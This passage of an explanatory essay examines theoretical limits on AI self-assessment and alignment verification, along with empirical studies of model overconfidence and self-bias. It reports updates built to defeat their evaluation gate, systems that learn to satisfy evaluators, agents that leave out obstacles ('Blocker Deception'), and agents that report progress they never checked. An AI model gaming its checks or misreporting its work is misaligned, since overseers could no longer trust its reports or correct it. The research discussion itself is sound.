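Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) make a more careful argument in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, where the system may abstain. They call a system accurate if every answer it gives is correct, and trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate. A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving each problem that a person can solve with a proof. They prove that no system has all three properties.

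One of their examples concerns an AI system that judges whether programs stop on every input. They construct a program, G, which works roughly like this:

1. G receives a program P and a text T.
2. It checks whether T is a complete record of the AI system examining P and concluding that P always stops. If not, G stops.
3. If it is, G runs P on the input (P, T) and then outputs something different from P's output.

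If the system is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only after the system has correctly concluded that P always stops. Anyone who trusts the system can therefore prove that G always stops, but an accurate system can't reach this conclusion itself. If it did, some text T would record that conclusion, and on the input (G, T), G would keep running itself on the same input and never stop.

The people's proof assumes that the system is accurate. If the system reasoned from the same assumption about itself, it would answer "always stops", and the assumption would be false. Another AI system that trusted the first could give the same proof as the people, so the theorem doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that they do. A person would face the same problem with a program that depended in this way on that person's own verdicts. Developers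 could train a new version of the system to answer correctly about G, but the new version would have its own equivalent of G. Turing's sequence of ever stronger theories follows the same pattern.

The definitions are also very strict. A system that gives one wrong answer in a billion isn't accurate in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and a system that solves every problem except G doesn't count as having human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan call the result worst-case and say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. G has to check each step of the system's calculation, so for a language model it must include the model's weights. Without tools, the model would fail on G because the question doesn't fit into its context.

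Similar theorems hold for systems with a time limit and for a form of calibration. In the calibration theorem, the system answers "halts" with some probability p, which must be either 0 or within 0.25 of the probability that the program in question halts. The counterexample is a program that runs the system on the program's own text many times to find out whether p is above 1/2. The program runs forever if p is above 1/2 and stops if p is below 1/2. If p is exactly 1/2, it probably never finishes the comparison. Every p above 0 is therefore too far from the program's halting probability, so p must be 0. The system then never answers "halts" for this program, even though the program almost certainly halts.

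This requirement is much stronger than ordinary calibration, because a forecaster can be well calibrated over 10,000 programs and still be completely wrong about this one.

### Does a self-model have a blind spot?

In *Representational Incompleteness*, Nova Spivack argues that every system that models itself has a permanent blind spot. The supporting theorem is the contrapositive of Lawvere's theorem, applied to a table s(a)(x) that gives a's representation of x. A computer has checked the proof.

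Lawvere's paper already contains a version of his theorem without exponentials, and Roberts has since removed most of the remaining structure. This weakens Spivack's claim to have a strictly more general result than Lawvere's because it doesn't need a cartesian closed category.

The larger problem is that a missing row doesn't imply missing knowledge. A system can store every entry of the table, including every s(a)(a), and compute the changed diagonal from them on request. Nothing about the system is hidden, even though the changed diagonal isn't a row of that table. A single trained model that describes itself also supplies only one row, so a fact about which rows are missing can't show that its description is wrong. Spivack is right that adding rows doesn't help, and he accepts that people can make systems much more interpretable and certify parts of what they do.

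Spivack's companion piece, *Scaling Doesn’t Fix the Self-Model Problem*, says that outside evaluators don't face the same barrier. An outsider can write down a pattern missing from a system's table, but this gives outsiders no general advantage, because limits of the kind Rice proved apply to every program that judges programs, whether or not it judges itself. CONTRARY defeats ASSESS even if ASSESS belongs to another company, as long as CONTRARY can run a copy of it.

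### Certifying a system that keeps changing

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses such limits to argue that nobody can fully verify that a general AI system is aligned, meaning that it stays within the bounds people set for it. The paper treats alignment as a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and counts a system as general if it can carry out any computation and rewrite itself. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every such system whether it is aligned.

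Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that the question is undecidable for arbitrary models but argue that people can build systems with proven alignment from proven components. Another possible reply is that real computers are finite. Gumbau Mezquita grants that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though it may take enormous computing resources. Such a search doesn't provide a guarantee for all finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no program can decide which sentences are true in every finite structure, because for any program one can write a sentence describing a completed run, which some finite structure satisfies exactly when the program stops. But someone who runs a model on particular hardware doesn't need a guarantee for every possible finite machine.

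Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program into its next version. If Φ makes some aligned programs misaligned, then under mild conditions no program can decide, for every program, whether Φ will change its alignment. The proof applies Rice's theorem again, since whether Φ preserves a program's alignment is also a property of that program's behaviour.

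Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that a lasting certificate is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. This goes too far, because the theorem is about all programs, whereas a certificate only has to cover one. For example, a program that looks for factors of numbers might be allowed to rewrite its search method any number of times. A fixed outer part that no rewrite can change prints "not prime" only after multiplying two factors greater than 1 and getting the original number. Later versions may identify more numbers as not prime, so the behaviour can keep changing, but one short proof shows that no version ever gives a wrong answer. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes in this way can avoid the theorem, but counts it as a loss of generality.

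The paper's argument about supervision has a similar gap. Gumbau Mezquita reasons that only another general AI system could adequately supervise a general AI system, and that this supervisor would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor can be as simple as HOL Light's kernel if the system has to supply a proof with each action. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the system then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

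The most practically relevant result doesn't depend on self-reference. For any verifier that only tests a system on finitely many inputs, there is a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. A proof can avoid this limitation by covering all inputs, but developers judge trained models mostly by testing them. Gumbau Mezquita notes that whether a particular model misbehaves outside the tests is an empirical question.

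### One question in a thousand

To see how much the diagonal argument can affect reliability, suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and an assessor marks each answer "right" or "wrong". For 999 of them, such as whether 91 is prime, the correct answer doesn't depend on the mark. The last question is "Will the assessor mark your answer to this question wrong?"

| Model's answer | Assessor's mark | Is the answer true? | Is the mark correct? |
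|---|---|---|---|
| yes | right | no | no |
| yes | wrong | yes | no |
| no | right | yes | yes |
| no | wrong | no | yes |

If the model answers "yes", either mark is mistaken. If it answers "no", either mark is correct, and marking it "right" also makes the answer true. The diagonal argument therefore forces at most one mistaken mark, and the assessor can still be right 99.9% of the time. If the assessor may leave an answer unmarked, it can skip this one and mark the other 999 correctly.

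Replacing the last question with "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" forces the model to get that question wrong, but it can still answer the other 999 correctly.

Suppose a test finds 120 mistaken marks. The last question accounts for at most one of them, so the other 119 must have causes unrelated to the theorem, such as a lack of knowledge or a calculation error.

### When the questions depend on the verdict

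The 99.9% figure depends on how often such questions come up. If an adversary who can predict the assessor's marks controls 500 of the model's 1,000 answers, the assessor may be wrong about all 500. It can abstain on them, but then it marks only half of the answers. An average can also hide how serious a single failure is. A gate that is right about 999 minor updates but wrong about one that switches off a system's safeguards is also right 99.9% of the time.

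Moser and colleagues study a gate that faces this kind of adversary. They construct an update that works like CONTRARY. It runs the gate on itself and performs better than the current system only if the gate rejects it. They describe this as the extreme form of a familiar problem, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of doing the task well.

Asking for less, such as finding one good update whenever a list of proposals contains one, doesn't help. The list can consist of copies of the current system and one update that is good only if the search doesn't choose it.

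Limits on time and on the number of proposals help. The gate can run each proposed update for a fixed number of steps and compare the results. An update can't defeat this gate by running it, because the gate needs more steps than the update has. But the gate measures only what happens within the limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls.

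Even without an adversary, a prediction about a system can fail if the system reacts to it. Suppose a monitor predicts whether an AI agent will finish a job on time, and the agent can read the prediction. If the agent slows down when the prediction is "on time" and speeds up when it is "late", either prediction can turn out wrong. A probability forecast may still be accurate if the agent reacts gradually, as in the bank example. The simplest solution is to withhold the prediction until the agent has finished.

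Keeping the gate secret is a similar but incomplete defence against adversaries. Moser and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies when the gate is hidden, because it covers every possible update, including one that happens to contain a copy of the gate. An attacker without a copy can't write that update on purpose, but may be able to learn how the gate behaves by submitting many updates and seeing which it accepts.

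## How well do AI models judge their own work, and is self-reference the cause of their errors?

AI models often misjudge their own work even when no adversary is involved. If the diagonal argument explained these errors, they would be concentrated in questions whose answers depend on the model's own verdict, such as "Will the assessor mark your answer to this question wrong?" Testing this requires evidence about what models get wrong when they assess themselves.

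A 2022 Anthropic study found that language models could often predict which questions they would answer correctly. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers often got worse when they tried. Since then, developers have built reasoning models, which write out their working and can revise it before they answer. Models also now carry out long tasks as agents, so they have much more to judge than a single reply.

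### Confidence in an answer

One way to measure calibration is to group answers by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and average the gaps. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, did this for MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects. They asked the open model Qwen3-32B whether its answers were right and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. The average gap was 7.3 percentage points.

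Calibration can improve a lot with training. When an untrained assessor judged answers by Llama 3.1-8B, a smaller model, and stated its confidence in words, the average gap between its confidence and the share of answers that were right was 16 points. Xiao and colleagues trained an assessor on about 10,000 of that model's past answers, each marked right or wrong, and the gap fell to 1.7 points. Such assessors also work well on other models' answers, but less well on other kinds of question, where they need some new examples to adjust their confidence.

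### Forecasts before a task

Models are usually too optimistic about tasks they haven't started. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher forecasts for the tasks they could solve. Larger and newer models were generally no better at predicting their success, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were less overconfident.

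The same team also offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a solved task and costing $1 for a failed one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half, and accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average. Models could see the results of their earlier attempts, but all of them stayed overconfident. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 still learned to decline more contracts and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models' choices were close to rational given their forecasts, so they earned less than they could have mainly because those forecasts were too optimistic.

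Newer models have the same problem. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports how often AI agents expected to succeed at tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, by 22 and 38 points. On a harder set of tasks, all three lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. In the conjecture experiment of August 2026, the gap between forecast and actual success was even larger, about 51 points.

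### Reviews of finished work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges its work better once the work is done. It used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real software. One copy of a model wrote the change, called a patch. Other copies estimated the probability of success from the task alone, after reviewing the patch, or after a review in which they had to search for bugs.

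| Model | Forecast before the task | After an ordinary review | After a search for bugs | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 73% | 61% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 77% | 62% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 61% | 47% | 27% |

Seeing the patch didn't help the models tell success from failure. For a random pair of one working and one faulty patch, Claude's ordinary reviewers gave the working one the higher estimate 55% of the time. Its forecasters, who hadn't seen the patches, did so 64% of the time. GPT and Gemini showed smaller differences in the same direction. With only 100 tasks, each difference could be due to chance, but none of the models showed the expected improvement. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the solution needed the exact name of a browser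 setting. The reviewer saw a neat patch and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

Searching for bugs made the estimates more realistic. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for faulty patches than for working ones, which suggests that the search found real faults. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for both, so the search corrected some of its optimism but didn't make the faulty patches easier to pick out.

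Estimates made partway through a task were not much more useful. Confidence fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Barkan and colleagues asked the working model itself after each step and found that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident instead. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that a single score for all steps mixes real foresight with the difficulty of the task and how far along the run is. For example, if failing runs tend to be longer, an agent that simply loses confidence at every step will appear to foresee failure.

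*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the further step of noticing an error and correcting it, by planting errors in conversations with 14 open models that don't use long reasoning. The same error, such as "The answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1, was either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. On average, models reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 also had a large gap, 41.4%. The gap was small in reasoning models, and some did slightly better with their own errors, which is a considerable change since 2023.

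The 64.5% applies to planted errors, which the models often had the knowledge to correct. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if a user had written them. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. In most of the other cases, we can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

### Reports of what was done

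An agent may also give a misleading account of its work even when it has the relevant facts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models did not mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this behaviour under the name "Blocker Deception".

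Agents also report progress that they haven't checked. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research, describes one that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the learning algorithm it was trying to improve. The agent made such statements after changing the code or starting a job, without first measuring the result.

Checking a model's self-report with a second model won't necessarily reveal its errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with their behaviour. When other AI models rated samples of the behaviour, their ratings tended to agree with the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same samples did not. So a model and an AI judge may agree only because they share a bias.

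### Do the answers depend on the verdict?

In almost all these tests, the facts don't depend on the model's assessment of them. Barkan and colleagues collected the forecasts for their short tasks separately from the attempts. Kaddour's reviewers judged patches that already existed, and 1 + 1 is 2 however the model rates its answer. A file is missing whether or not the agent's output mentions it. None of these cases involves a program like CONTRARY, which obtains a verdict on itself and then does the opposite, so the diagonal argument explains none of the errors.

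The estimates Barkan and colleagues collected during longer tasks are a possible exception, because a model that has just stated its confidence might work differently afterwards. But the errors don't fit the pattern expected from the diagonal argument. CONTRARY fails when the verdict is optimistic and succeeds when it is pessimistic, so it produces errors in both directions, whereas the models' errors are mostly optimistic. Across all the methods Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

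Self-reference might still matter in a looser sense, if models judge work badly *because* it is their own. Lawvere's theorem doesn't predict this, since CONTRARY can defeat another company's assessor just as easily. But if it were true, having a different model judge the work would solve much of the problem.

### The same work with a different author

To test whether self-reference causes these errors, researchers keep the work the same and change who appears to have written it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software patches and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. The models rated each patch in the same reply, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the patch was part of the user's message. They gave higher ratings when the patch was in their own part of the conversation, especially if it was wrong. In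 a new conversation, they rated a working patch above a faulty one in 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% in a later turn and 89% in the same reply. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

So models are biased towards their own work, but this accounts for only part of their overconfidence. Kaddour's reviewers were fresh copies that saw the patch as someone else's work, and they were still far too optimistic. They were also much worse than Khullar's models at telling good patches from bad ones, probably because their tasks were harder.

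Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's patches higher, which may partly reflect quality, because GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks. But all four averages were too high, so exchanging reviewers didn't remove the overconfidence.

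The same caution applies to reports that AI judges prefer their own answers. A judge may choose its own wrong answer just because the question is too hard for it. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) replaced the judge's inferior answer with a similarly inferior one from another model and asked the judge to choose again. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1-8B gave its own inferior answers an average 39.1% chance of being the better ones, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave those from other models. Across all the experiments they repeated, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The remainder varied, and for Gemma-2-9B it was 22.9 percentage points.

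*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also removed differences in writing style. Ten recent models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made them. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average. But the other models also rated some of these selections highest, and two models gave nearly everything the same score. After Chae and colleagues allowed for both, the models' average preference for their own selections was practically zero.

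They then added labels, some of them false. Labelling a selection "your own" instead of another model's raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of which model had made it. Khullar and colleagues had found that a patch's place in the conversation matters, but that telling a model it wrote the patch makes little difference. The two results may differ because judgements of taste are easier to sway than judgements about whether code works. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

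An AI judge can be biased even when it didn't write the work it is judging. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behaved like them. This suggests that an independent reviewer should come from a different family than the model that wrote the work, and behave differently from it.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

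If models could sense their own uncertainty, as people can before anyone else notices it, they should predict their own successes better than other models can. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained in the same way to predict Llama's success, was right 78.2% of the time. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more about the subject matter.

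This comparison could hide some self-knowledge, because models tend to find the same questions hard. In *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), pairs drawn from three models of similar size were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. One model's difficulty with a question is therefore a fairly good predictor of another's success. So Ashuach and colleagues looked at the questions where only one of the two models was right. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from the numbers inside each model as it read a question. For factual questions, classifiers using the model's own numbers did about 5% better than those using the other model's. For mathematics, they did no better.

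*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) describes Gnosis, a small addition to a model that reads the numbers the model computes while answering and predicts whether the answer is correct. Gnosis has about 5 million parameters, but it did better than external judges with billions. This is evidence that models contain information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't fully use. Because Gnosis is a form of self-assessment, its success doesn't suggest that self-assessment runs into a logical barrier.

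Other experiments test whether models can predict their own behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) used a stricter comparison, with a second model that had nearly identical knowledge. A model's answers to questions about language, such as grammar, matched its own word probabilities no better than the similar model's answers did. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict other models because they use the same learned concepts for both the behaviour and the prediction, which doesn't require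 them to observe their own processing.

Lindsey also tested for such observation by altering a model's internal numbers to represent a concept and asking whether it detected anything unusual, which Claude models sometimes did. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, repeated the test on four open models because they had no access to Claude's internals. They added cases in which the prompt was strange but the model was unaltered. The models often reported tampering in these cases too, which suggests that they had detected something unusual without identifying its source.

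Overall, a model judges itself about as well as another model judges it, and the small differences researchers have found favour self-assessment.

### Explanations from training

Tsui's study has the most direct evidence that training is one cause. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in collections of training examples. The median example had none in five ordinary collections, while the medians were 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Models trained on the ordinary collections had therefore seen many replies that were right from the start and few in which the writer noticed a mistake and corrected it.

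Tsui then trained Llama 3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, which reduced the gap between how well it corrected a user's errors and its own by 76%. The model also improved on mathematical errors, though almost none of the examples were about mathematics, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the gap by an average of 89.3% across the 14 models, without any training. A theorem about all possible assessors can't explain the gap if adding one word removes most of it.

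Rewards for guessing could explain some of the overconfidence. Suppose a training exercise gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by always guessing. A penalty for wrong answers can make "don't know" the better reply, as in the competition on whether programs stop. The exercise also doesn't reward the model for stating its confidence accurately, because only the answer counts.

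This explanation fits the one-sided errors, but none of the experiments above isolates the effect of such rewards. One could test this directly by training two otherwise identical models with different penalties for wrong answers and comparing their forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues mention work by Damani and others that adds a reward for calibration to training. Xiao and colleagues also show that a model can learn much better calibration from a record of right and wrong answers. Most models don't have such a record when someone asks how confident they are.

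### When checking is easier than producing

Self-checking works well when a check is simple and doesn't repeat the reasoning that may have gone wrong, as when a model multiplies the factors it has found or submits its proof to Lean. Software partly allows this, because an agent can run its program against a set of tests, which is much easier than writing the program. Kaddour's reviewers could read files but not run code, so an agent that can run tests should do better than they did. Careful reading can also be enough. One failing patch added a field to the list of data that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer thought the change looked right and gave it an 85% chance of passing. The reviewer searching for bugs followed the data to the next function, saw that it left the field out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

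Checking an answer is no easier than producing it when both depend on the same knowledge. A model that misremembers a date will probably repeat the mistake if it checks the date from memory, so it has to look the date up. Forecasting whether it will succeed at a task is harder in another way, because there is no result to check yet.

A check that is easy for a simple program can still be difficult for a language model. A program can check a plan for stacking blocks, for instance, by following the moves and making sure each is allowed. Yet Kaddour and colleagues cite a study by Stechly and others in which models did much worse on planning tasks when they criticised their own plans. It is safer to have the model write the plan in a form that an ordinary program can check.
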